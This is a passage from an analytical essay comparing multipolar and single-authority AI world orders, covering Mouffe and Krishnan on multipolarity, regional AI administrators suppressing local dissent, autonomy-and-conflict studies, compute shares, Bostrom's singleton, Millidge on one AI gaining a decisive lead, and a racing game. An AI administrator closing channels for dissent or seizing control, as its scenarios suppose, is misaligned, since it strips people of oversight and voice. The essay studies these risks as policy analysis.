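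In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in a joint statement that it was "only up to the people of the country" to decide whether their state was democratic. Mouffe had written in 2009 that such questions "should be decided by the people concerned" and that Westerners should not tell others how to organise their societies. In September 2022, as he annexed four Ukrainian provinces, Putin said that Western governments had no moral right even to mention democracy. Krishnan observes that Putin's argument was now only about states and left out people altogether, including those whom Western governments had wronged.

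China's government has also produced what looks like an official equivalent of human rights. Krishnan describes a 2021 white paper that defined human rights as happiness, which the state provides through welfare and other benefits. The definition left out the right to question the government or to organise freely. Xi has used the same idea to defend the camps in which the state "re-educates" Uyghur Muslims, saying that the camps have made people happier. In India, a government note linked the country's democracy to Hindu culture and to traditional caste councils, many of which enforce hierarchies of caste and sex.

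Mouffe anticipated part of this. She acknowledged that authoritarian rulers have sometimes used "Asian values" as an excuse, but said that this was no reason to dismiss the notion. Her reply is fair, though limited. The American government justified the invasion of Iraq in the name of democracy, and Krishnan did not give up on democracy because of it, so the abuse of "Asian values" needn't discredit that idea either.

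However, people who opposed the Iraq war could use the idea of democracy against the government that invoked it, whereas it isn't obvious that a Uyghur prisoner could use the idea of multipolarity against Xi.

By Panikkar's test, a genuine equivalent of human rights has to protect people's dignity, including when their own government threatens it. Benefits that the government can take away from anyone who complains don't do this, so the white paper's version of human rights fails the test, and nobody needs to appeal to a specifically Western value to say so. When the Lausan collective republished Krishnan's essay as *Why the left must question the language of 'multipolarity'*, its editors took a similar position. They agreed with her about the autocrats but objected to her phrase "universally accepted standards", because many people who are not autocrats also dispute what democracy and human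 rights mean.

Multipolarity may also do less for Mouffe's economic aims than she hoped. She blamed much of the anger in the world on neo-liberal globalisation, but several powers can share one economic system. Vijay Prashad, a historian whom Krishnan criticised for his enthusiasm about a multipolar world, now makes a related point in *The World Order Beyond Polarity* (2026). He welcomes the openings that American decline creates, but says that shifting centres of power do not by themselves break up corporate monopolies.

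Krishnan's objection is hardest to answer on the question of who applies the test. Mouffe leaves the judgment to the people concerned, but in Xinjiang they can't give it. Her position needs the unstated premise that people must be free to decide such questions before anyone can respect their decision. They would have to be able to criticise their government and organise against it without going to prison. If Mouffe accepted that premise, she could condemn the camps as firmly as Krishnan does, but she would be asking every region to meet the same condition.

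## Dissent inside a regional AI order

If a single AI administrator can close the channels for dissent worldwide, a regional one may be able to close them in its region. Suppose the world is divided into ten regions of 800 million people, each governed by its own AI. The valley's 60,000 people and the 40 million who need the dam very probably live in the same region, because they depend on the same river. The regional administrator can replace "no sum" with $80,000 a head and flood the valley, just as a global one could.

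The general argument has five steps:

1. Each person lives under one regional administrator.
2. If that administrator can defeat any challenge from inside the region, it can close any channel for dissent there.
3. Only other regions could then make it reopen the channel.
4. Regions that accept one another's legitimacy, as Mouffe wants, leave one another's internal affairs alone.
5. Dissenters in each region therefore depend on their administrator's goodwill, as they would under a global one.

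Several powers could thus keep channels open for governments, as Mouffe claims, without keeping them open for the people those governments rule. Smaller units don't help much either. In a regional parliament with 1,000 seats, the valley would have ten times the share it would have in a world parliament of the same size, but still less than a tenth of a seat. The 40 million's share would also grow tenfold, from about 5 seats to 50.

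Mouffe wants agonistic politics inside democracies too, but she accepts that some regions will not be democracies. Krishnan's complaint that multipolarity shields authoritarian rulers applies most to those regions. A better reply to the complaint is that it overlooks what other regions can do without force. They can take in refugees, set an example, criticise, and compete.

### What other regions can do

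Bostrom lists several ways other states limit the harm when one state fails, including emigration, competition, the example they set, foreign intervention and technology that spreads from abroad. But the failures he has in mind are stagnation and ruinous economic systems. Rivals would not notice a failure in a region that pays the valley dwellers $6 billion and gains $12 billion for everyone else.

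Emigration can put great pressure on a ruler who needs the people who leave. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, before the government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands more East Germans left through it, and within two months the Wall was open. In 1980, by contrast, Cuba's government got rid of many discontented people by letting about 125,000 Cubans sail from the port of Mariel.

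An AI administrator whose factories and hospitals ran without human workers would lose less when people left, so it would have less reason to build a wall to keep them in. Leaving would be easier, but departures would put little pressure on the administrator to change. Emigrants would also need somewhere to go, and another highly automated region might not want them. The valley dwellers would have to give up the land to leave, which is what the administrator had already asked them to do.

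A visible alternative may help them more. If another region had served 40 million people with several small dams and left its valleys alone, the valley dwellers could show that people need not choose between one large dam and going without. A closed border makes such examples harder to see, but does not always hide them. Smugglers have carried South Korean television dramas into North Korea on memory sticks for years, despite harsh penalties. A smuggled AI model might be more useful, because the valley dwellers could use it to check the administrator's welfare estimate. But an administrator that read every message could find the smugglers more easily than North Korea's police can. Even if everyone in the valley knew of a better plan, they would still need a way to make the administrator adopt it.

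Outside criticism has helped people threatened by real dams. In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar project on the Narmada river. Villagers facing displacement found allies abroad who won them a serious hearing, and in 1992 an independent review commissioned by the Bank condemned the resettlement plans. But India could do without the Bank. The following year it gave up the rest of the loan and went on building with its own money, and the prime minister inaugurated the finished dam in 2017. A rich regional AI order might need outsiders even less, unless it depended on foreign chips or models.

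An agreement not to interfere need not rule out this kind of help. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the Soviet Union, promised both to stay out of one another's internal affairs and to respect human rights. Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow to report violations, and Western governments took up its reports. The promise gave the dissidents a standard to appeal to, but by 1982 the authorities had jailed or exiled most of the group's members.

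A strict ban on interference would rule out interventions that stop mass killing. Vietnam's army overthrew the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, ending a regime under which well over a million Cambodians had died. Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its territory, but the invasion stopped the killing faster than outside criticism would have. However, a rule that allowed armed rescue would be open to abuse. Putin, for example, said he was protecting the people of the Donbas when he invaded Ukraine.

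Competition between regions is the least reliable help for dissenters, because it rewards strength. It has sometimes given rulers a reason to share power. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, partly because so many men without it had fought in the war. A region that fought with machines would not have this reason to share power. If its AI also ran on the dam's electricity, rivalry with other regions would give it another reason to flood the valley.

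### Does self-rule reduce conflict?

If people can't count on help from outside their region, they might be safer with some self-rule inside it. The closest evidence comes from ethnic groups with territorial autonomy, meaning their own government within a larger state. In *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015) studied groups worldwide from 1946 to 2009 and counted outbreaks of territorial civil conflict, such as wars over independence.

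| Position of the group | Group-years | New territorial conflicts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of central power, no autonomy | 6,291 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Share of central power and autonomy | 1,635 | 10 | 0.61% |
| Autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 0.45% |
| Neither | 10,490 | 100 | 0.95% |

Groups with both kinds of power look surprisingly violent, but Cederman and colleagues point out that these groups tend to live in larger and more ethnically complex states.

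Their statistical models account for such differences. Among groups that had never fought the government, those with autonomy alone had about 75 per cent lower odds of starting a conflict than those with neither autonomy nor a share of central power. Among groups that had already fought, the estimated reduction was only about 28 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Groups that had already fought but held a share of central power still had less conflict, whether or not they also had autonomy.

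They give several reasons why autonomy may come too late. After a war, neither side trusts the other to keep its promises, and the rebels may have split. When one Moro organisation in the southern Philippines accepted autonomy in 1996, a more radical one rejected it and fought on. Regional institutions can also supply money and organisation for another rebellion. Nigeria did better after the Biafran war ended in 1970. It gave the defeated Igbo an amnesty and brought them back into the civil service, and more than forty years later the war had not resumed.

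Governments may grant autonomy mainly to the groups they fear. To account for this, Cederman and colleagues used the same comparison of British and French colonies that Wucherpfennig and colleagues used to study inclusion in government. The estimated benefit of autonomy became much larger. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because colonial history predicted autonomy only weakly.

Taking autonomy away is especially dangerous. In the two years after a group lost it, the odds of a new conflict were about six times as high. Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, looked separately at how separatist movements begin and how they turn violent. A recent loss of autonomy raised the yearly chance of a group starting a peaceful separatist campaign from 0.8 to 7 per cent. Counting repeat wars, it raised the chance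 of an existing campaign turning to war from 2 to 12 per cent.

Germann and Sambanis also found that 90 per cent of separatist movements began peacefully and two-thirds never became violent. Those that did had usually campaigned for years first, nine on average. A regional government would therefore often have time to respond, though a dam may take less than nine years to build.

Other studies are less favourable to self-rule. In *Decentralization* (2006), the political scientist Dawn Brancati compared thirty democracies from 1985 to 2000 and found that decentralisation can reduce ethnic conflict directly, by giving people more say over their own affairs. But it can increase conflict indirectly, by encouraging regional parties that reinforce ethnic identities. Lyon (2010), reviewing Brancati's book *Peace by Design*, reports that she recommends institutions that limit the strength of such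 parties, for example through the timing of regional elections and the method of choosing an upper house. Lyon doubts that statistics alone can explain how these conflicts work.

Mouffe would have a different reason to object to Brancati's advice. A regional party is one of the main ways a local minority can organise and try to win, so weakening it may reduce conflict by closing a legitimate channel for dissent.

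Wimmer (2012) goes further than Brancati and argues that federalism, like other formal institutions, does not prevent civil war, and that the underlying distribution of power matters more. This can be reconciled with the evidence for autonomy, because a constitution can call a province autonomous while the capital makes all its decisions. In the models of Cederman and colleagues, groups with autonomy had a lower risk of conflict, but groups in formally federal states had a higher risk. In an AI order, a valley council would be autonomous only in name if its officials had to follow a system that the region's capital controlled.

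The amount of self-rule may matter too. *Does Political Decentralization Exacerbate or Ameliorate Ethnopolitical Mobilization?* reports a computer simulation in which weak and moderate decentralisation made ethnic mobilisation more likely and strong decentralisation made it less likely. In *Territorial arrangements and ethnic conflict management*, Neudorfer, Theuerkauf and Wolff ran otherwise identical tests with measures from ten data sets and got partly contradictory results, so the choice of data also affects the answer. The evidence that losing autonomy is dangerous seems firmer than any single estimate of how much autonomy helps.

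### Who draws the boundaries

Self-rule can also move conflict from the national to the local level. Juon (2024), in *Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence*, studied 139 multi-ethnic states from 1989 to 2019. Full autonomy was associated with about 69 per cent less risk of violence against the central government than no autonomy, both for the group that dominated an area and for its minorities. On average, autonomy had no clear effect on violence between local groups. But when only one of two groups had a share in the central government, autonomy was associated with an almost eightfold rise in the risk of violence between them, though from a very low level.

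One of Juon's examples is Aceh, in Indonesia, where autonomy ended a long separatist war. The former rebels then took complete control of the province and discriminated against its highlanders. In 2009 Acehnese militants killed protesters who wanted a separate highland province. The highlanders were in much the same position under Aceh's government as the Acehnese had been under Indonesia's.

New boundaries may simply create new minorities. Since 1991 Ethiopia has drawn its state boundaries along ethnic lines. Fiseha explains in *Intra-Unit Minorities in the Context of Ethno-National Federalism in Ethiopia* that this made the larger groups majorities in their own territories. Many people live outside the state meant for their group, which *Two dilemmas in the politics of ethnic federalism* (2025) calls the "minorities within minorities dilemma". Whoever governs a unit may also use its boundaries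 for gain. In 1998 the Ilaje-dominated government of Ondo state in Nigeria issued a map that put an oil-rich area in Ilaje territory, and fighting between the Ilaje and the Ijaw followed.

An impartial outsider wouldn't necessarily do better. The British lawyer Cyril Radcliffe had never been to India when he arrived in 1947 to divide Punjab and Bengal between India and Pakistan, and many people saw his ignorance as a sign of neutrality. He had about five weeks to draw the borders, and he gave Pakistan the Chittagong Hill Tracts, although nearly everyone there was non-Muslim. In the early 1960s the Kaptai dam flooded much of the area's best farmland and displaced about 100,000 people, and in 1964 Pakistan ended the area's special status. After the area became part of Bangladesh in 1971, its leaders asked in vain for self-rule. An insurgency followed and lasted until a 1997 agreement promised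 limited autonomy.

In *Peace through Self-Determination*, Schulte uses the Hill Tracts as a case study and argues that autonomy fails when it offers too little self-rule and when strong inequalities create new grievances. The Hill Tracts had both problems, as well as a long war before the agreement.

An AI could draw boundaries with much better information than Radcliffe had, but it would still have to decide what they were for. A line that kept each language group together might cut a river basin in two. A vote alone couldn't settle the boundaries, because somebody would first have to decide whether the valley or the whole basin should vote.

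Some communities would be divided wherever the borders ran. The Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. If regions followed the dominant languages, Kurds would probably be a minority in three of them, under three AI systems with different rules about schools and speech. Germann and Sambanis found that groups with separatist relatives across a border were more likely to make separatist claims. A regional ruler might therefore treat family ties as foreign interference, and an AI could monitor every call between relatives in different regions.

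### Three designs for the valley

In the simplest regional order, one AI rules each region. The valley dwellers would have to hope that another region took up their cause and that their own ruler cared what that region thought. Otherwise, the best they could expect would be generous resettlement.

In another design, AI advises an elected regional government. If the AI stated in its report on the dam that the $80,000 was an assumption, ministers would have to defend their choice in public. The 40 million would be only 5 per cent of the region's people, so the valley could prevail by persuading enough of the other 95 per cent, most of whom would have little at stake.

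This design could turn into the first without anyone changing the law. Ministers may stop rejecting the AI's advice, because a minister who rejects it will be blamed if things go wrong, while one who follows it has an excuse. Opposition parties would need their own AI adviser, built by different people, or they would be arguing from the government's estimates.

A third design gives the valley its own council, with control over its land. One precedent is the Val d'Aran, a Pyrenean valley with about 10,000 people and its own language. It has its own government inside Catalonia, which is itself an autonomous part of Spain.

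The valley's council could also adapt the region's AI to its own values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for chatbots and other AI services in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Communities would adapt copies of a shared base model, and the model's provider would remain responsible for basic safeguards. The provider would have to decide which changes to forbid, and Leibo and colleagues expect this to remain very difficult. In the valley, the provider would have to decide whether a local system may treat land as having no price.

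Leibo and colleagues suggest people might "vote with their feet" by moving to communities whose AI suits them, but they doubt this would work if people have close ties to where they live. Such ties are strong in the valley. Suppose 6,000 of its people would gladly take the $100,000, but the council won't let them sell to the dam's builders. The regional government wants the dam, so it befriends the 6,000, and the council comes to see them as traitors. This resembles the uneven representation that Juon found dangerous. Giving both groups a voice in the regional government might reduce the danger, and so might letting the 6,000 leave with compensation even if the dam is never built.

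To leave the 40 million a channel too, the council could be allowed to block the dam for only ten years, while the region looked for other sources of water and electricity. After that, two-thirds of the regional parliament could overrule the council. The valley might still lose, but only after a long public argument and time to find allies.

Local control combined with an elected regional government fits the evidence on autonomy better than either alone, especially if the valley gets its council before any fighting starts and the region can't easily abolish it. But this doesn't require ten regions, because a single world government with an elected parliament could give the valley the same council, ten years and two-thirds rule.

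The advantage of having several regions is that governments outside a region could object if it abolished the council. Austria objected on behalf of the German speakers of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, Schulte's other case study. It brought the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, when some South Tyroleans were beginning to use bombs, and Italy granted the province extensive autonomy in 1972. Austria had a special interest in people who spoke its language, and a 1946 agreement with Italy gave it grounds to complain. The valley dwellers would need another region to have a comparable reason to care about them and a recognised right to object on their behalf.

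## Relations between regional AI orders

Regional AI orders would check one another only if each could refuse the others without losing technology it depends on, and few countries could do that today. A region would struggle to defend the valley dwellers, for example, if its own hospitals ran on chips it had to buy from the government it was criticising.

### Who has the computing power

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (how much work linked AI chips can do together) and China had 15 per cent.

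A newer estimate puts China's share lower. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This estimate is based on customs and production records, whereas the older figures came from a list of known clusters, so the difference between them doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that the cluster figures for China are lower bounds. But even if China had twice as much computing power as the newer estimate suggests, the United States would still have more than three times as much as China.

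China is trying to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects its main producer, Huawei, to turn out less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The United States isn't self-sufficient either, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have about 15 per cent of the world's computing power in 2031, Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with about 69 per cent.

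Countries may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Segal suggests that technology companies could cut a weaker state off from computing power or models in a dispute over, say, taxes.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting around export controls by using American chips remotely in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone in the world who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power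 to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian company that wants to build a large data centre with these chips therefore needs permission from the US government, regardless of Brazilian law.

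### Laws, models and machines

A world can have many AI laws, many models, or many powers that control the machines the models run on. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

Laws vary the most. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, examined 327 policy documents from 2015 to 2024. The documents came from two regional bodies, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and two wider groupings, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and the G20. The researchers sorted the documents by theme with the help of a language model, then checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes were connected.

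All four bodies covered the same ten core themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate, but proposed different ways to address them. To reduce bias in AI, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials of new systems, while the African Union wants data that reflect African cultures. The African Union also wants control over its data to prevent "digital colonialism", whereas APEC wants data to cross borders freely to help trade. Turobov and colleagues call different rules that achieve similar results "functionally equivalent". Panikkar's equivalents of human rights are based on much the same idea, and Mouffe would probably welcome it in AI governance.

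The study relies on policy documents, which show what governments say they want, so it can't establish that the different rules achieve similar results. APEC and the G20 are poor examples of a path independent of the United States and China, since both countries belong to them. Their members also agree most easily on subjects such as education and climate adaptation, where no government has to give up power over another.

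Chinese companies make strong AI models, and the French company Mistral makes some too, but most countries rely on models from abroad. A region can download and adapt an open model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. The developer can't take the model back, but the region still needs chips to run it.

Control of the machines is the least evenly spread, and the United States would like other countries to accept this. New India Abroad (2026) reported that the US delegation at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 urged governments to adopt what it called "real AI sovereignty", built on American technology. A country that accepted could write its own laws and perhaps train its own models. Suppose the valley's region accepted and its parliament then voted to protect the valley. The foreign company that ran the region's data centres could threaten to leave if it had been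 counting on electricity from the dam.

Segal doubts that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea can catch up if progress keeps requiring huge amounts of money and energy. Chatham House argues that spreading AI beyond two countries would reduce those two countries' leverage and lower the risk of groupthink in the industry, though it adds that a multipolar AI world may bring new dangers. But to refuse the leaders, a region may need only enough chips and open models to keep its hospitals, courts and power grid running for a few years after a supplier cuts it off. That is a much lower standard than catching up, and a union of middle-sized countries might meet it.

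### Hui's objection to digital large spaces

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, gives a reason to think that even separate chips and models would not be enough. In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) he examines Schmitt's *Großräume*, the large spaces that leading powers would close to outsiders, and looks for a form of coexistence beyond both nation-states and these enlarged versions of them. A digital *Großraum* would consist of networks, platforms and data centres under one power. Hui objects, roughly, that dividing the planet into these spaces creates more competitors without changing what they compete to build.

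Hui calls for "technodiversity". He argues that each culture's techniques express a picture of the world and a sense of how to live in it, a combination he calls "cosmotechnics", and that there is no single universal technology that some cultures have more of than others. One of his examples is the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years because he cuts only through the natural gaps in the ox. Hui also discusses the Chinese reformers who, after the Opium Wars, hoped to adopt Western ships and guns while leaving Chinese thought intact. He thinks they failed because technology and thought could not be separated. A country that adds its own values to an imported AI system is similarly assuming that it can adopt the technology without the thought behind it.

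Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese language models answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, which gives Hui some support. A technodiverse AI for the valley might have no data field for the price of land, and start from the duties people owe to the land. That would be a deeper change than altering a model's answers, but Hui offers more a general direction than a design, and nobody knows whether such a system would work well enough for people to rely on it.

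Competition between regions is a bigger obstacle. The Chinese reformers wanted Western guns because British guns had defeated China. A region that limited what its AI could do to rivers or people might lose to a region that did not, and it would then lose both its independence and those limits. The diversity Hui advocates would therefore need protection from this competition.

### The case for a single order

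A single global order could stop an arms race between regional ones. Bostrom argues that any singleton (a world order with one decision-maker at the top), good or bad, can solve global coordination problems, some of which may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers at the top. His first example is arms races, which are expensive even if no war follows and could end in extinction with future weapons. Each power may want to stop but still have good reason to continue, because it can't be sure the others would stop too.

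Bostrom adds that one state might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. A singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space and stop competition from favouring whatever survives best over what people value.

Dividing control of AI among more powers can increase the risk of a global disaster. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of ten regions had a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing an engineered disease that spreads worldwide. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one release within ten years would be about 63 per cent. With a single administrator whose own yearly risk was 1 per cent, it would be less than 10 per cent. Because the disease would spread worldwide, even careful regions would be exposed to a release by a careless one.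 Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues that the present patchwork of AI rules can create and worsen harms across borders, and that a central coordinating mechanism could help.

This is a strong argument, and Mouffe doesn't really answer it in her writings on world order. A fishing treaty can collapse without much harm to the treaties around it, but a single failure to contain a disease might kill a large part of humanity.

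However, the argument supports a common authority to control pathogens and the most dangerous AI systems; it doesn't justify letting that authority set taxes in Peru or decide whether to flood a valley. A "watchman" that enforced a few limits would be enough, if its makers could agree on those limits and keep it from expanding its role.

The transition to a singleton could also be the most dangerous stage. Bostrom accepts that trying to create one by force while other powers could still resist would carry its own risks.

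### Two arguments for several AIs

Duettmann, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, emphasises that danger more. Rivals with nuclear weapons might attack first merely because they believed that one country's AI project was about to give it control of the world. Duettmann, who works at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI, also expects ruthless people to fight for control of an organisation with ultimate power. The organisation's values might become permanent even if much of the world rejected them, and it would probably put less effort into detecting deception by its own AI than many independent groups would.

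She concedes that with many powers, advanced tools for biological and computer attacks could spread to many people, any of whom might threaten civilisation. She also accepts that someone might always be trying to take over, and that societies could get stuck in "multipolar traps", where everyone acts sensibly alone and all end up worse off. She claims only that people have explored a multipolar world too little, not that it is certainly better. Her version ranges from a few government projects to a dense network of AI agents, companies and institutions, and Mouffe's regional powers fall near the government end.

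Mouffe's weakest argument is that unipolar government has historically been accompanied by totalitarianism and genocide. No government has ever ruled the world, so the examples must be states that concentrated power at home, and Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were two of several great powers. That history is as much a reason to avoid concentrating power within a region as to avoid concentrating it globally.

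Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, focuses on whether a world with one dominant AI or several is more likely. To win control, the first advanced AI would have to double its abilities in much less time than its rivals needed to catch up. With a six-month lead, it would be only four times as capable as the next AI if abilities doubled every three months, but 67 million times as capable if they doubled every week. Millidge expects the slower case, because training a new model takes months and each gain seems to require more resources than the last. He calls his evidence weak and circumstantial, and notes that an AI able to improve itself without retraining could move faster.

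A leader that failed to win quickly would face a coalition. Five rivals could together outweigh a leader four times as strong as each of them. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which human players combine to stop the largest empire because they see that it will keep growing.

The distribution of computing power makes this less reassuring. If the American share is 72 per cent, a coalition of every other country would have only 28 per cent. Those countries do have other sources of power, including armies, factories and, in Taiwan's case, the chip plants. Competing companies also own much of the American share, so some of the balancing might happen inside the United States. But the government would remove that check if it took over those companies during a crisis.

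Millidge sees one real advantage in having several AIs. If the first turned out badly, people could learn from it and do better with the second, whereas a singleton gives them only one attempt. A single dangerous AI might also do only limited damage if most of the others were safe and defence was at least as easy as attack. If attack was much easier, that AI might take over anyway.

He concedes that competition could wear away good values even if every AI started with them. Suppose two regional AIs start with economies of equal size. One spends a tenth of its income on looking after people and invests the rest, so its economy grows by 90 per cent a year. The other invests everything and grows by 100 per cent. After fifty years, the second economy would be about thirteen times as large as the first. The first region could survive if others respected its borders, but otherwise it would have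 to choose between looking after its people and staying independent.

Millidge's strategy games also tend to end with two huge alliances in permanent war. This is a balance of power, but nothing like Mouffe's order. He suggests that AIs might do better by agreeing to divide resources according to their strength. That would be the kind of prudential agreement Mouffe has in mind, though people in the weaker regions might have little say in it.

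### A game between two regions

Whether prudential agreements would hold depends on what each side gains by breaking them. For example, two regions might each be preparing a new AI administrator. A careful region tests its administrator fully before giving it power, while a fast region skips most of the tests. The table lists region A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
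| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

A common ruler could change this by penalizing any region that went fast. Going fast gains a region exactly 1 whatever the other region does, so if the ruler caught every offender, a penalty above 1 would make being careful the better choice. If it caught only a quarter of offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

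The regions might also manage without a ruler if they played the game again and again. Suppose each is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. Let the discount factor, d, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A region that stays careful gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A region that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good if

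3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. The threat is believable too, because once one region has decided to go fast forever, the other does best by going fast as well.

A discount factor of one-third is a low requirement. If a round lasts a year, even a government that valued next year's benefits at half of this year's would stay careful. Secrecy raises the requirement. If a violation takes k rounds to discover, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3, so a government with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep the agreement if it expected to be caught after four years, but not after five.

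The threat of retaliation does not deter cheating if going fast once wins a permanent lead. The loser could then do nothing to hurt the winner, so the cheater would get 4 in every round and the other region 0. At any discount factor, 4 forever is better than the 3 forever that cooperation gives. Patience makes the temptation greater, because a patient government cares more about the years in which it would be ahead.

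If a permanent lead is possible but not certain, and has probability p, being careful is worthwhile only if the discount factor, d, is at least 1/(3(1 − p)). At even odds, d must be at least two-thirds, and once p reaches two-thirds, no d below 1 is high enough. A ruler's penalty would also fail if it came after the cheater had become too strong to punish, so inspectors would have to find the violation before then.

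The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds aren't estimates of how real governments behave. They do show why Millidge's question about the speed of AI progress matters so much for Mouffe's order. Regional powers can restrain one another in roughly the way she hopes if a six-month lead gives little advantage, but not if it decides everything. Millidge is right that racing can also be protective, since a follower that stays close makes it harder for the leader to win outright, but this gives every region a respectable reason to go fast.

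The payoff of 4 could be too high, which would make cooperation easier. If both governments believed a region that skipped the tests would probably lose control of its own AI, going fast alone might be worth less than 3. Each would then prefer to be careful as long as it expected the other to be careful too, so they would still need to reassure each other.

### Common rules without a common ruler

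Thaler's dilemma for Mouffe was that regional powers must either share some rules or live in a state of nature. The game suggests that a few rules could be enough, but that each region would need a way to check whether the others were following them.

Arms control has had successes and failures. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's governments destroy nearly 2,700 missiles without the involvement of a world authority. The treaty held for three decades before the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it after signing by running a huge secret programme.

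Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, but easier than limits on biological weapons. Inspectors could track chips and data centres, because very few factories make advanced chips and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. If outsiders can't narrow that range, a treaty that relied on their figures would leave a lot of room for cheating. Better software could also let a region do more with the chips it had declared.

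Duettmann hopes that AI can help with verification. She describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code to check in advance whether the other will cooperate. Two regions might negotiate through such programs and trust the result more than a signed agreement. But the check would cover only the programs used in the negotiation, so a region could still hide a second system. Engineers also can't yet reliably predict what a large model will do by reading its parameters.

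Chip suppliers could impose the penalty without a world government by refusing to sell to a region that failed an inspection. The US rule of November 2026 shows that one supplier can already cut off customers across much of the world. But a Chinese company faces the rule's licence requirement because of where it has its headquarters, and it can't escape the requirement by testing its models more thoroughly. The rule also gives China a reason to build its own chips, which would in time weaken the threat of a cutoff. For chip supplies to support a common rule, the suppliers would have to be bound by the same inspections as their customers.

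Neither of the leading powers has agreed to a single global AI administrator. The United States opposes the idea most openly. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes a US policy of setting standards in practice by spreading American technology. Mouffe might see this policy as a continuation of the old unipolar order, because a country can reject a world government and still want the world to use its technology.

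China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for global AI governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised in the summer of 2026 to work through the UN on the major issues (China Daily, 2026). China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). This gives smaller countries a second partner to bargain with, which is part of what Mouffe wants from a multipolar world. But the organization doesn't give those countries' citizens a say, and a forum where China has great influence is unlikely to examine how China's government uses AI on its own people.

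The UN has made few decisions on AI despite much discussion. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first main session in Geneva in July 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including every country on formally equal terms makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The second session, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to work towards "common understandings", which are still far from a treaty. The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts, which might slow the race more than a weak treaty would if its findings convinced both powers that a rushed AI would endanger the country that built it.

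On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the United States and China took opposite positions. Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Even if the two countries had agreed, the Council could not have punished either of them, because each can veto its decisions.

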